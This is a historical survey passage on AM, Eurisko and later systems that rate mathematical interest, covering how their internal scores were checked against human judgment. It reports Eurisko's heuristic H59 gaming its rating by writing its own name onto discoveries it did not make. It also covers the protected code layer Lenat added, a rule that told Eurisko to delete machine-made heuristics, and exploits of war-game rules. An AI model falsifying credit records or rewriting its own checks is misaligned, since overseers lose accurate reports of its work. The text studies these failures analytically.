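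The best evidence against drift comes from the experiment in which Lenat set all the starting Worths to 200. By the end of a run of about a thousand tasks, the Worths of many original concepts, and of most new ones, were very close to those in the normal run. AM had investigated the overrated concepts and found little of interest. It took longer to reach the underrated ones, but their Worths rose quickly once it investigated them.

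This result is evidence against the kind of drift that starts with a small accident, such as a program always using the rule it happens to rate slightly higher. AM avoided this drift partly because a concept with a low Worth could still reach the top of the agenda if there were good reasons to work on it, and because Worth declined over time. But the result does not show that the usual Worths were right, because both runs used the same heuristics, and a bias in them would have produced the same errors both times.

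Lenat thought that AM had judged its new concepts quite well, since those he considered failures ended with much lower Worths than those he considered successes. He was less satisfied with its predictions of how valuable individual tasks would be, which were often far off. But AM's ratings were not always wrong when they differed from his. He disliked the time it spent on numbers with unusually many divisors because he "knew" that primes were far more valuable, but this work led to one of AM's two best ideas, which the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied in 1915.

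Lenat considered AM's most serious limitation to be that it could give a new concept hardly any heuristics of its own. When it created primes, for example, it filled in a template that made any conjecture interesting if it linked primes with divisors or multiplication. AM could also judge a new concept by heuristics written for older, more general concepts, since these applied to more specialized ones too. As it moved further from its starting concepts, it came to judge numbers by heuristics meant for objects of any kind.

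Lenat blamed this lack of new heuristics for the end of AM's progress. The standards of judgment stayed the same but became worse at distinguishing good ideas from bad ones as the concepts changed. This can happen without Worth rising or falling steadily away from a concept's true value. AM also ran short of memory near the end of its runs, so its late decline had more than one cause. A typical run lasted only about 200 tasks and an hour of computing time. The evidence supports the claim that AM's ratings were biased and became less informative, but it does not establish that they drifted.

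### Later measures of mathematical interest

Later programs faced the same difficulty. Colton and colleagues surveyed five programs, including AM, and found six common considerations in judging a concept or conjecture: support from examples, novelty, surprise, range of application, complexity and relevance to a task set by the user. They pointed out that a program often has to judge an idea as soon as it appears, but it may not become clear until much later whether the idea interests mathematicians.

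One of the five, Susan Epstein's GT, worked in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. It could prove some of its conjectures, such as the statement that a graph is a tree exactly when it is connected and has no cycles. Proof gave GT a check on truth that AM had lacked, but not a measure of interest, so GT still needed other rules to choose which conjectures to pursue. One of these rules favored pairs of properties whose definitions started from similar simple graphs.

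*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) replaced hand-written measures of interest with learned ones. The paper's system, FERMAT, begins with a set of mathematical concepts and applies fixed rules to produce new definitions and conjectures. For example, one rule turns the relation "x times z equals y" into "some z exists for which x times z equals y", which means that x divides y. FERMAT sends its conjectures to Z3, an existing theorem prover.

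The measure of interest is a short Python program that scores each concept based on what the system has found so far, and the scores guide what the system does next. A language model writes new versions of the measures that have done best. Occasionally, a language model also extracts useful code from successful measures and adds it to a library for later versions to use.

To evaluate a measure, the system lets it guide a series of explorations and counts how many well-known concepts they reach from a list fixed in advance. Each concept on the list earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The formal objective is to find the measure *I* with the highest expected value of

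r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. If γ were 0.99, a concept found after 100 steps would count for about 0.37. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the learned measures led to significantly more discoveries in elementary number theory and finite fields than hand-written ones.

The list is a grounded performance signal because the system cannot change it. If a measure gives high scores to endless compositions of composition, the explorations it guides will turn up few concepts on the list, and the system will tend to discard the measure. But the signal rewards only rediscovery, so a valuable new concept earns 0, the same as a useless one. The list is therefore a proxy, and its usefulness depends on whether the qualities that lead to known concepts also lead to good new ones.

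*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compared several measures directly with mathematicians' choices. The main data came from Mathlib, a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs. Gangloff used three signs that people had singled out a theorem: contributors had marked it as a main result of its file, it appeared on one of four lists of notable theorems, or it had a name in its documentation. There were 3,205 marked theorems and 1,684 named ones, and the three groups overlapped little.

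The study then took pairs of theorems from the same branch of mathematics, one that people had singled out and one that they had not, and scored each measure by how often it ranked the first higher. Random ranking would score 0.5, and perfect ranking would score 1.

| Measure | Marked as a main result | On a list | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
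| Number of levels of earlier results beneath the theorem | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Use in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Combined features of statement and proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Combined features and language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature did as well as the combination. Adding information about later use changed the combined scores by at most 0.003. This suggests that a program could estimate a theorem's interest as soon as it has a proof, which is when AM-like systems need the estimate. When the language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was also given the proofs, it matched the combined features on marked and named theorems and did better on the lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to the model having learned which results people teach and regard as landmarks. The model dates from 2024,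 and a newer one might do better.

Gangloff also tested whether the three groups reflected one shared standard. A single set of feature weights scored 0.758 on marked theorems, while weights adjusted for that group scored 0.783. Since chance is 0.5, the shared weights kept 91% of the adjusted weights' margin above chance (0.258 of 0.283). They kept 99% for the lists and 98% for named theorems. Giving each branch of mathematics its own weights did not improve the predictions.

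The agreement makes it more plausible that a program can learn from people what is interesting. But people had thought even the theorems that nobody singled out worth writing down, so the test did not include the kind of useless material that AM produced in quantity. The ratings also did not affect which theorems existed. In an exploring program they would, and a measure that favors long proofs of short statements could lead the program to produce short theorems with long proofs whether or not anyone had a use for them.

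## Eurisko and the heuristic that credited itself, 1976–1983

AM revised the ratings of its concepts as it ran, but it could not rate or change the heuristics that created them. Its successor, Eurisko, which Lenat conceived in 1976, treated heuristics as one more subject to explore, like sets or numbers, so that heuristics could rate, change and create other heuristics. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes the program's work in eight fields, including fleet design for a war game, elementary mathematics and the design of computer chips.

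### Heuristics as concepts

Lenat expected this to be a simple extension of AM, but his first attempts produced almost nothing but useless rules. Each heuristic consisted of two blocks of Lisp code, one for its condition and one for its actions. Many blocks were more than a page long, and a small change to one usually ruined it. Small changes had worked in AM because a mathematical concept often took only a few lines of Lisp. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in AM's definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists, which is a sensible concept.

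Lenat therefore split each heuristic into many small slots, which correspond to AM's facets. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce usable heuristics again. Lenat printed one of AM's heuristics in the new form in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980). It applies to predicates, which are tests that are either true or false.

| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| Condition | Predicate P is true less than 5% as often as the average predicate |
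| Resources needed | 10 seconds of computing time and 300 memory cells |
| New task | Find generalizations of P |
| Changes to Worth | P down 10%, its specializations down 50%, its generalizations up 20% |
| Good example | Generalizing "equal sets" to "sets of the same length" |
| Bad example | Generalizing "equal sets" to "sets with the same first element" |
| Own Worth | 600 |
| Record | 3 good conjectures and 1 bad; 2 good tasks and none bad |

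The heuristic changes the Worth ratings of other concepts. If P, one of P's specializations and one of P's generalizations each have a Worth of 500, the heuristic changes them to 450, 250 and 600 respectively. The heuristic is itself a concept, with a Worth of 600, so another heuristic can change its rating in the same way.

Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules. Eurisko later defined such a class, mainly for aesthetic reasons, and kept it because it detected that these rules usually took much longer to run on other heuristics than on ordinary concepts. Lenat explained that testing a heuristic might require creating and testing a dozen concepts. Measuring a heuristic's value therefore took longer than measuring a concept's, and depended on the ratings of everything the heuristic had produced.

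Eurisko also corrected a fault in AM's agenda, where outdated reasons for a task kept their full ratings. Before carrying out the top task, Eurisko recalculated the task's rating and moved it down the list if it now rated below the next one. Lenat stored this control procedure as concepts too, so that Eurisko could improve it, but he reported that its attempts always resulted in bugs.

### Worth and MyWorth

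Each concept could have two ratings between 0 and 1000. *Worth* measured how useful the thing was in its own field, and *MyWorth* measured how useful the program's record of it had been to Eurisko. MyWorth reflected how compact the record was, how much computer time it had wasted and whether changes to it had been fruitful. Lenat's example is the record for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game.

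| Rating | At first | Later | Reason for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 500 | 100 | Ships with energy guns kept losing simulated battles |
| MyWorth | 500 | 400 | Eurisko looked for analogies with other weapons and found little |

A weapon's quality needs a separate score from its value as a subject of study, because there can be much to learn about a poor weapon and nothing more to learn about a good one. With a single number for both, Eurisko might have stopped putting energy guns on ships merely because it had failed to find an analogy.

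The fall in Worth was based on battle results, but these did not show why energy guns failed. The guns failed because a ship could carry enough armor to make them harmless. Eurisko instead generalized from the fact that the guns cannot hit anything at long range, and created a heuristic against relying on weapons that are useless at a particular range. Lenat thought the heuristic was good, even though Eurisko had reached it by mistake.

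The two ratings are harder to separate for heuristics. Unlike an energy gun, which is meant to win battles, a heuristic is meant to help the program make discoveries, so its usefulness in its own field also depends on the program's records.

### A change that Eurisko judged correctly

Eurisko divided a heuristic's condition into a quick test of whether the heuristic might apply and a slower test of whether it did. A heuristic labeled H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic suggested generalizing anything with such a record. One attempt to do this changed the AND joining the conditions in H12's quick test to OR, so the new version, H12′, would pass that test if any one of the conditions held.

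Suppose two conditions are independent, one true in 20% of cases and the other in 30%. Both hold in 6% of cases and at least one holds in 44%, so H12′ would go on to the slower test about seven times as often as H12. That extra work would be worthwhile if it revealed new uses for the heuristic. Eurisko deleted H12′, which Lenat reported had passed the quick test much more often than H12 but the slower one no more often. He also reported that its quick test saved no noticeable time.

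Eurisko then created several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including these:

- Never replace AND with OR in a heuristic's condition.
- Never generalize a heuristic's quick test.
- Never change the main connective in a slot.

A single failure could not show which of these lessons was right, and most of them were likely to be wrong or too extreme. Eurisko therefore followed each one only some of the time and recorded in detail how it performed. It eventually kept the first and a variant of the second.

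Eurisko compared H12 and H12′ by counting uses and measuring time, so the comparison didn't rely on a rating of either heuristic. H12′ also differed from H12 in only one respect, so it was clear which change had caused the result. But the method depended on accurate records, and Eurisko's heuristics could edit them.

### H59

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it but at first could not understand what made it so good, so he monitored it as it ran. Whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of the conjecture's discoverers.

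Johnson (1984) gives a similar account in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a journalist's article that draws on an interview with Lenat. He wrote that the heuristic looked for the new concepts with the highest Worth and put its own name in their MyCreator slots, which recorded who or what had created them. According to Johnson, the heuristic performed no useful function.

Lenat was the source of the story in Johnson's article, so the article doesn't independently confirm it. Lenat also kept Eurisko's code private. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding files for both programs in a Stanford archive in 2023, after Lenat's death, and reports that another user later got Eurisko running with almost no changes. The code makes it possible to check how the program worked, but Lenat's description remains the main evidence for what H59 did.

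The trick worked because Eurisko raised the Worth of heuristics whose names appeared on valuable discoveries. If each credit closed a tenth of the gap between a heuristic's Worth and 1000 (Eurisko's actual formula may have been different), a heuristic that started at 500 would rise to 550, then 595, and reach 999 after 59 credits. An ordinary heuristic would have to contribute to 59 valuable discoveries, and its failures would lower its Worth along the way. H59 added its name only to conjectures that Eurisko had already rated highly, so it gained credit without risking failure.

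The conjectures may have deserved their ratings, but Eurisko assigned credit for them wrongly because it treated a heuristic's name in a list as proof that the heuristic had contributed. Eurisko would have made the same discoveries without H59, so Agogino and Tumer's measure would have given H59 no credit. The error also affected Eurisko's later choices, because it chose applicable heuristics with higher Worth when other considerations were equal.

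Johnson wrote that the heuristic had, in effect, "learned how to cheat", but neither account suggests that H59 represented a goal or planned anything. Eurisko produced many variations on its heuristics, and one that happened to write its name beside valuable results would gain Worth. The outcome still fits the modern description of specification gaming. H59 falsified the record to which Eurisko applied its scoring criterion, but it did not change the criterion itself. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes some of Eurisko's heuristics as "capturing the very criterion that scored them", which is a little too strong for H59.

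### The protected layer

Lenat could delete H59, but he found it particularly difficult to prevent other heuristics from taking credit in the same way. He could have added a check that removed a heuristic's name from a discovery unless the heuristic had run before the discovery appeared. However, the check would have been part of Eurisko's code, which the heuristics had full access to. If a heuristic had deleted the check, rules like H59 could have collected credit again. A second check to protect the first would have had the same weakness.

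Lenat's solution was a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. Such a layer can reject names that don't belong on the list of discoverers if every change to the list has to go through it. But if heuristics can write to the list directly, they can bypass the check without modifying it. Lenat did not specify what the layer contained or report how well it worked, so it is unclear how many ways of gaining false credit it blocked.

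Even a completely accurate list of creators would not show how much each heuristic had contributed. A heuristic that made a trivial change to a valuable concept could be correctly listed as the creator of the new version but deserve little of the credit. The layer also could not ensure that Eurisko had rated the concept correctly.

Eurisko's layer protected code from changes but, unlike Samuel's fixed term for piece advantage, did not supply a new measure of success. It also prevented Eurisko from correcting mistakes in the protected code. This probably did little harm, since bugs had followed when Eurisko changed its control procedure.

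Another fault, which did not involve false credit, appeared during an experiment that Lenat called "daring but ill-advised". Eurisko created a heuristic that classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and directed Eurisko to eliminate them. The heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first, which ended the problem.

This was luck, as Lenat acknowledged. If Eurisko had held eleven machine-made heuristics, including this one, and deleted them in random order, it would on average have deleted five others first. Protecting the records of authorship would not have helped, because the rule used those records to identify the heuristics to delete. A better safeguard would have been to follow a sweeping new rule only some of the time and record the results, as Eurisko did after H12′ failed.

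### The Traveller tournaments

Fleet design gave Eurisko a measure of success that a heuristic could not improve by adding its name to a list. In Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in the science-fiction series Traveller, each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships. More than 100 pages of rules govern how the ships work. Lenat estimated that each ship had about 50 adjustable features with about ten possible values each, which gives about 10^50 possible designs. Tactics were usually trivial, so the better fleet generally won.

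Lenat added 146 concepts from the game by hand and gave Eurisko a starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko then altered the fleets and simulated battles between them. Johnson put the number at about 10,000, and Lenat reported 1,300 hours of computing time, which works out to about 8 minutes per battle. After about every 12 hours of running time, Lenat reviewed the results and removed heuristics he thought were bad. He later gave himself 60% of the credit for winning and Eurisko 40%.

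After each battle, Eurisko listed the differences between the two fleets and turned them into possible design rules. If the winner had thicker armor and smaller ships, for example, "use thicker armor" and "use smaller ships" would each explain the victory. Eurisko first checked these rules against its records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and tested them in further battles.

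These tests were meant to divide credit between two changes. If armor helped and small size hurt, a fleet with only thicker armor would do better than one with both changes. The method would be less reliable if the two changes helped only in combination, because each new fleet would have only one of them. Eurisko also encountered cases in which fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. In those cases it kept all the competing rules, lowered their Worth and tried a very different design.

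The simulations were an imperfect measure of success in the tournament. Lenat had written heuristics that could end a battle early, for example by predicting a winner when one side's advantage kept growing. Eurisko's fleets also fought one another rather than human players' fleets. Energy guns fell to a Worth of 100 because almost all the ships in the simulations eventually had heavy armor. Most human players in the 1981 tournament used little armor, so energy guns may have been more useful against them than the rating suggested.

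Some important designs came from accidents. In one battle, a badly designed fleet avoided total defeat because it included a tiny, very agile ship that the enemy could not hit. Eurisko made it a rule to include one such ship, then searched until it found a design that could destroy that kind of ship. Gradual changes led to a more general rule of favoring choices that were nearly but not quite extreme. The final fleet, for example, had 96 ships instead of the maximum of 100.

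Most of Eurisko's ships were slow and heavily armored and carried many small weapons. Most opponents had about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had used a mathematical model to look for the best fleet and also settled on about 20 very large ships. In a typical tournament battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost 5. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and its opponent had 1.

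Eurisko's fleet won the 1981 tournament, which had six knockout rounds. In the final, Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave the tiny ship in front, withdraw and repair the others, and in effect restart the battle. His opponent did some calculations and surrendered. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and banned repairs, but Eurisko won again with a fleet made up mostly of fast, unarmored ships.

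Lenat told Johnson that the organizers had announced the final 1982 rules only about a week before the tournament. Eurisko could adapt in time because some of its general heuristics, such as the preference for nearly extreme designs, still applied. Lenat also said the organizers had told him they would end the tournaments if he won a third time, so he did not enter in 1983.

The victories are strong evidence that the fleets were good under the tournament rules, but weaker evidence for Eurisko's method of learning heuristics, because Lenat did not report how well a simpler program would have done with the same number of simulated battles. He did report such a comparison for a simulation of biological evolution. The animals hardly improved when mutations were random but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations.

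Lenat said that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" in the game, not fundamental principles of naval design. One loophole was in the rule for crew hits, which reduced a crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. With a crew of 100, the same hit would have left only 10.

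Because of how the rules distributed damage, most of the ships also carried a single laser solely to absorb it. Lenat did not consider exploiting such loopholes a failure, since his goal was to win the tournament. The battle results directly measured success in the game but were only a proxy for success at sea, and learning from them gave the program no basis for favoring designs that would also work there.

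Running time was another outside measure, and Eurisko used it when it modified its own Lisp code. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, which checks whether two expressions are the same object in memory, and a more general test, EQUAL, which checks whether they have the same contents. Eurisko found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and began to replace EQUAL with EQ in its own code to save time. This occasionally improved the program, but Lenat wrote that most of the substitutions were "downright bugs", because EQ can give the wrong answer where EQUAL gives the right one. Eurisko eventually defined a class of Lisp functions that were fast but dangerous to use.

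## Human judgment as the hidden signal in AM and Eurisko

Simulated battles gave Eurisko an outside measure of success in fleet design. AM had no such measure in mathematics, so Lenat judged its results himself. He also chose its starting concepts and changed its heuristics when people disliked how it behaved. Both programs therefore relied on a person's judgment as well as their own internal ratings, and the reported results mostly reflect the two combined.

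### Lenat's grades for AM's concepts

Lenat graded the roughly 200 new concepts that AM defined:

| Grade | Number | Lenat's description |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | About 130 | AM had defensible reasons for exploring the concept, and a mathematician might have considered it |
| Significant (included in the 130) | About 24 | Useful, a source of further ideas or well known to mathematicians |
| "Losers" | 60 or 70 | No promise even at the start, such as the set of even primes |

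He also counted two moments of insight, in which AM's reasoning surpassed his own, and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection".

By this count, about 65% of the concepts were acceptable and 12% were significant. But Lenat graded the concepts after AM had produced them, so his standards could have shifted to suit what it had found. FERMAT's list of known concepts avoids this problem because its designers fixed the list in advance. Lenat wrote that a comparison with human mathematicians would be desirable but was beyond the scope of his thesis. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether 130 out of 200 is a good result.

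Lenat's evidence that AM judged its own concepts well was that the losers ended with much lower Worths than the winners. *Evaluating AM* (1978), a revised version of his evaluation chapter, adds that this was true "in all but two cases". The revision marks for removal the conclusion that AM had judged its concepts well and the count of insights and misdirections. The cuts include both favorable and unfavorable passages, so they may only have been meant to save space.

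The agreement between Worth and Lenat's grades is weaker evidence than it seems. Lenat wrote the heuristics that raised and lowered Worth, so the agreement may only mean that they captured his taste. AM also averaged 1.5 tasks on each loser, about half as many as on each winner. Because Worth declined with time, a neglected concept would end with a low Worth whatever its merit. In a better test, mathematicians would have graded the concepts without seeing the ratings, after AM had spent equal time on each.

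### How people influenced AM

AM's discoveries depended heavily on the starting concepts Lenat chose. When he removed just equality, AM no longer discovered numbers. His heuristics also drew on discoveries that people had already made. AM ran its rules forwards from simple concepts, but Lenat explained how a program might find primes by working backwards. He started with primes and found a general rule that would lead to them, then found a rule that would lead to the divisors the first rule needs, and continued until he reached simple starting concepts.

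Lenat acknowledged that if a program's author already knows an idea, the heuristics "might unconsciously encode a path to that knowledge". He called AM's heuristics "compiled hindsight" and considered them an unfair advantage in any comparison with a person starting from set theory.

Lenat's experiment with plane geometry is some evidence that AM's heuristics could do more than lead it to number theory. He added definitions of points, lines, angles, triangles and several kinds of equality, but no new heuristics. AM then derived congruent and similar triangles, among other familiar ideas. It rose one "level" of new concepts in geometry, compared with two in its original field, where it went from sets to numbers and then to primes and divisibility. Lenat still chose the starting concepts and decided which results were worth reporting.

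Lenat also changed AM in response to how it behaved. AM sometimes alternated between primes and numbers with unusually many divisors, because whenever work on one topic slowed, tasks on the other had a higher priority. Lenat did not think this was clearly wrong, but most people who saw it disliked it. He therefore added "focus of attention", the temporary extra reason for tasks similar to those AM had just carried out.

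An extra reason for focus of attention can change which task AM chooses. Suppose two tasks have the same weighted Worth of 600 and one reason each. The reason is rated 600 for the task on the current topic and 620 for the task on another topic. AM's formula gives them priorities of 360 and 372, so AM changes topics. If focus of attention adds a reason rated 200 to the first task, its priority rises to about 379 and AM stays on the topic. AM's internal rating thus includes people's dislike of topic switching.

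A user could also interrupt AM and raise or lower a concept's interest rating on a scale of 1 to 10. Lenat estimated that the best possible guidance would make AM two or three times faster, but he thought this an unfair test because the user would already know where the successful path led. When a user told AM that sets were more interesting than numbers, AM produced only elementary facts about finite sets.

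Lenat stated that all the discoveries and running times in his thesis came from "totally unguided runs". This rules out interruptions as the source of AM's success, but the starting concepts and the heuristics he had added after watching earlier runs could still have contributed to it.

The two moments of insight are the best evidence that AM's ratings contributed something of their own, because both began with topics that Lenat thought unpromising. One was the work on numbers with many divisors. The other applied Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, to angles. If 0 and 1 count as primes, any whole number of degrees up to 180 is within one degree of the sum of two prime angles, as 27 is of 13 + 13. Lenat "knew" that Goldbach's conjecture was useless and was unhappy to see AM trying to apply it. If he had been directing AM, he would probably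 have stopped both.

AM did not take these ideas far, however. It found a regularity in the prime factors of numbers with many divisors, and Lenat developed a small theory about these numbers by hand. He wrote that the best examples of AM's work were brought to "full fruition only by a human developer". He suggested that people could give such results back to AM as a basis for further exploration, and that this partnership might be the best way to use such systems.

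AM's discovery of numbers also depended on a person to recognize it. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) explains that AM weakened "equal lists" to "lists of the same length", then searched for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same length would be equal. It found that replacing every element with the symbol T worked. For example, (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both become (T, T, T), which can stand for the number 3. Lenat renamed the class of these lists "numbers".

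In a later paper with the same main title, *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) argues that AM had produced only particular tokens. By naming the class, Lenat supplied the idea that (T, T, T) represents every collection of three things. Haase concedes that this complaint may seem merely philosophical, since AM could define addition and multiplication on the tokens whatever they were called. But the name affected how much credit people gave AM, because a class called "bags of Ts" would have looked much less like a discovery.

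### Lenat's reviews of Eurisko

Lenat used his own judgment to weed out bad heuristics while Eurisko was designing its fleet. At one review for every 12 hours of the 1,300-hour total, he would have done this about 108 times. His interventions make it hard to tell how well Eurisko's own ratings separated good heuristics from bad ones.

Suppose Eurisko creates 100 heuristics, half of them good. A useful internal rating might keep 40 good ones and 10 bad ones, while a worthless rating might keep 25 of each. The surviving heuristics would be 80% good in the first case and 50% good in the second. If Lenat then removes nine out of ten of the remaining bad heuristics, those figures rise to about 98% and 91%, which makes the worthless rating look nearly as good as the useful one.

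The reviews also affected later runs, because a heuristic that Lenat removed could no longer create other heuristics or change their Worths. Any drift that depended on a bad heuristic could therefore develop for only about 12 hours before he had a chance to stop it. Eurisko kept improving its fleets, but this is weak evidence that its ratings would have remained sound without him.

The Worths of the heuristics Lenat removed would help settle the question. If most were already low, he was only speeding up what Eurisko would have done anyway, but if many were high, he was correcting its ratings. H59, the heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries, had a Worth of 999, so at least one of Eurisko's ratings needed correcting.

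Lenat credited 60% of the tournament victory to himself and 40% to Eurisko, but this split doesn't answer the question either. To measure each contribution, he would have needed to know how well each would have done without the other. If neither could have won alone, each would get credit for the whole victory under Agogino and Tumer's measure. The split is best read as Lenat's informal impression of who did more of the work.

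### Could other researchers tell how AM worked?

Even if Lenat's grades were fair, other researchers had trouble determining what had earned them. *AM: a case study in AI methodology* (Ritchie and Hanna, 1984) argued that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. The paper used AM as an example of a wider problem in artificial intelligence, where researchers build large programs whose theoretical content is unclear, leaving later researchers no stable base.

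Ritchie and Hanna pointed out that a researcher's written theory may not match the program in detail. The program's impressive behavior then seems to confirm the theory, and nobody tests it otherwise. In AM's case, the theory was that a large set of heuristics could guide mathematical discovery. AM's results would support that theory only if those heuristics, rather than something else in the code, had produced them.

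Lenat agreed strongly with the general lesson, though he wished Ritchie and Hanna had chosen another program to illustrate it. In a response drafted in 1982, he also accepted many of their detailed points. They had asked, for example, how AM handled its rules for suggesting new tasks. He explained that AM kept these rules in one long list and ran them all whenever the priority of its top task fell below a threshold. They had also asked how a rule's condition could refer to what AM had already tried. He answered that AM ran each set of relevant rules twice and kept a record of what had happened.

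The thesis described 243 rules, but by Lenat's estimate the program contained about 150, because he had often combined several into one large piece of code. He insisted that he had described AM's control mechanism correctly and that only the rules needed more detail. But the rules contained most of AM's mathematical judgment, so the missing detail made it harder to tell what had guided its discoveries.

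Most importantly, Lenat explained that the code his thesis had called "hacks" held knowledge of how to write programs in Interlisp, the version of Lisp he used, but no special knowledge of mathematics. He considered this code a fundamental source of AM's power, because AM worked by writing very short Lisp programs and testing them. If he was right, his experiments with AM's Worth ratings had left an essential part of the program untested.

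### Explanations of AM's success

Lenat and Brown's reply to Ritchie and Hanna, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, appeared later in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Lenat and Brown attributed much of AM's success to the way it represented concepts. As Lenat had argued in his 1983 paper on Eurisko, Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that standard changes to the code, such as combining two functions or removing an input, often produced a sensible new concept.

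The thesis had instead emphasized the heuristics, crediting them with AM's success and blaming its decline on the lack of new ones. The two explanations are compatible, since heuristics may have guided AM through a space that Lisp had already made favorable. But if someone kept the heuristics and replaced Lisp with a less suitable language, the thesis's explanation implies that AM should still do fairly well, while Lenat and Brown's implies that many more of its new concepts would be useless.

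In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an online discussion group, Dietterich (1987) identified a third explanation in a paper by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum. Lenat and Feigenbaum now thought that programs like AM and Eurisko were limited mainly because they lacked "a massive fraction of consensus reality", the everyday knowledge that people share. Dietterich objected that nobody had rigorously tested any of the three explanations, so more than ten years after AM, researchers still did not understand why it had worked.

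Dietterich proposed a fourth hypothesis, that AM's operations for creating concepts generated a space dense with interesting mathematics. A program that examines 200 concepts at random will find about 40 interesting ones if one in five is interesting, but probably none if only one in 100,000 is. On Dietterich's hypothesis, AM was in something like the first situation, so trying every combination would have taken more computation than following the heuristics, but not exponentially more. He also thought that Lisp mattered little, because AM rarely created concepts by altering their internal code.

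His evidence came from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who had devised a set of operations for generating new concepts from old ones. A program that simply tried them all rediscovered many of AM's concepts, including addition, multiplication, division, square roots, exponentiation and logarithms. The operations did not alter the internal code of the starting concepts, so these discoveries did not depend on the fit between Lisp and mathematics.

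Shen's result is good evidence that a program can reach much of elementary arithmetic without AM's heuristics, but weaker evidence about why AM succeeded. Shen devised the operations when the target concepts were already well known, so the choice of operations may have encoded the discoveries just as AM's heuristics did. The concepts Dietterich listed also do not include primes or numbers with many divisors. In Lenat's experiments, AM became at least 100 times slower when it chose tasks at random from its whole agenda, although he changed other parts of the program at the same time.

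Dietterich's argument against the need for everyday knowledge is also incomplete. He reasoned that AM had succeeded without it, which is a good objection if the question is why AM made its early discoveries. But Lenat and Feigenbaum were mainly explaining why such programs stopped making progress, and a program could make simple discoveries without the knowledge it needs for later ones.

Whether an unguided search can reach a discovery depends on how many steps separate it from the starting concepts. Haase noted that the number of possible new concepts grows only polynomially if a program combines its starting concepts once, but grows much faster if it keeps combining the results. With 115 starting concepts and one way of combining two of them, there are 13,225 combinations. If the program adds these to its starting concepts and combines everything again, there are about 178 million. A third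 round produces more than 10^16.

According to Haase, multiplication was only one step from AM's starting point and the operation that lists a number's divisors was five steps away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. But it would also have produced a great many other operations, and something would still have had to pick out these two as interesting. Haase thought that AM could do this because of the concepts it had defined along the way, which also helped Lenat recognize the results as known mathematics. An exhaustive search that leaves this selection to a person depends even more on human judgment than AM did.

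### Cyrano and the recovered code

Rebuilding the programs was another way to find out why they had worked. Haase, at MIT, first reimplemented Eurisko almost directly from Lenat's descriptions, then redesigned it as a program called Cyrano. Cyrano started from operations on sets and created the concept of numbers and operations on them. This is evidence that another researcher could reproduce an important early step without Lenat's involvement.

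Haase believed that AM had stalled partly because some of its operations could not use their own results. The operation that created numbers recognized only a few simple relations between lists, such as having the same length. Once it had turned lists into strings of Ts, it had no structure left to work on, and AM never used it successfully again. Cyrano instead created a separate class for each length, such as the class of all lists with five elements, and could then look for relations among these classes.

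Cyrano could also carry operations over to the new classes. Joining a list of two elements to a list of three gives a list of five, so joining lists becomes addition. In 1987, Haase expected this method to lead Cyrano to more advanced ideas, such as fractions and vectors, but it had not yet done so. Cyrano's early results support his account of how a program can form numbers. But they do not show how well Cyrano could judge which ideas were worth pursuing, because Haase, like Lenat, already knew which mathematical concepts he hoped to see.

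The recovered source code for AM and Eurisko allows more direct tests, though the findings so far are limited. Eurisko runs again, but this does not confirm that it can repeat its reported discoveries without Lenat's help.

Dietterich thought AM very rarely made new concepts by altering Lisp definitions, while Lenat considered this process central. AM's code could help settle how often it happened. Researchers could also compare Eurisko's fleet-design runs with and without regular human reviews. They could not fully reconstruct the original runs from the code alone, because they would also need to know which heuristics Lenat removed and when.

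## Holland's bucket brigade and rules that earn undeserved credit, 1985–1999

Eurisko's H59 could take credit for other heuristics' discoveries because it gave up nothing in return. In the learning systems of John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, a rule gives up part of its own credit each time it acts, and regains it only if later rules or the outside world give it credit. Holland called this method the *bucket brigade*, after a line of people who pass buckets of water toward a fire.

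Holland had worked on classifier systems since the 1970s and built the first one with Judith Reitman in 1978. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) traced the problem of rewarding early actions that enable later success back to Samuel's checkers program.

### Rules, messages and bids

A *classifier* is a condition–action rule that competes with other rules to act. At each step, sensors describe the world in a message of 0s and 1s, such as 1101. A rule's condition is a string of the same length that can also contain the "don't care" symbol #, which matches either digit. The condition 1#0# matches 1101 because the first and third symbols agree. The rule's action may change something in the world or post another message for other rules to match at the next step.

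Many rules may match at once, but only the highest bidders act. A rule's bid is

bid = c × r × s

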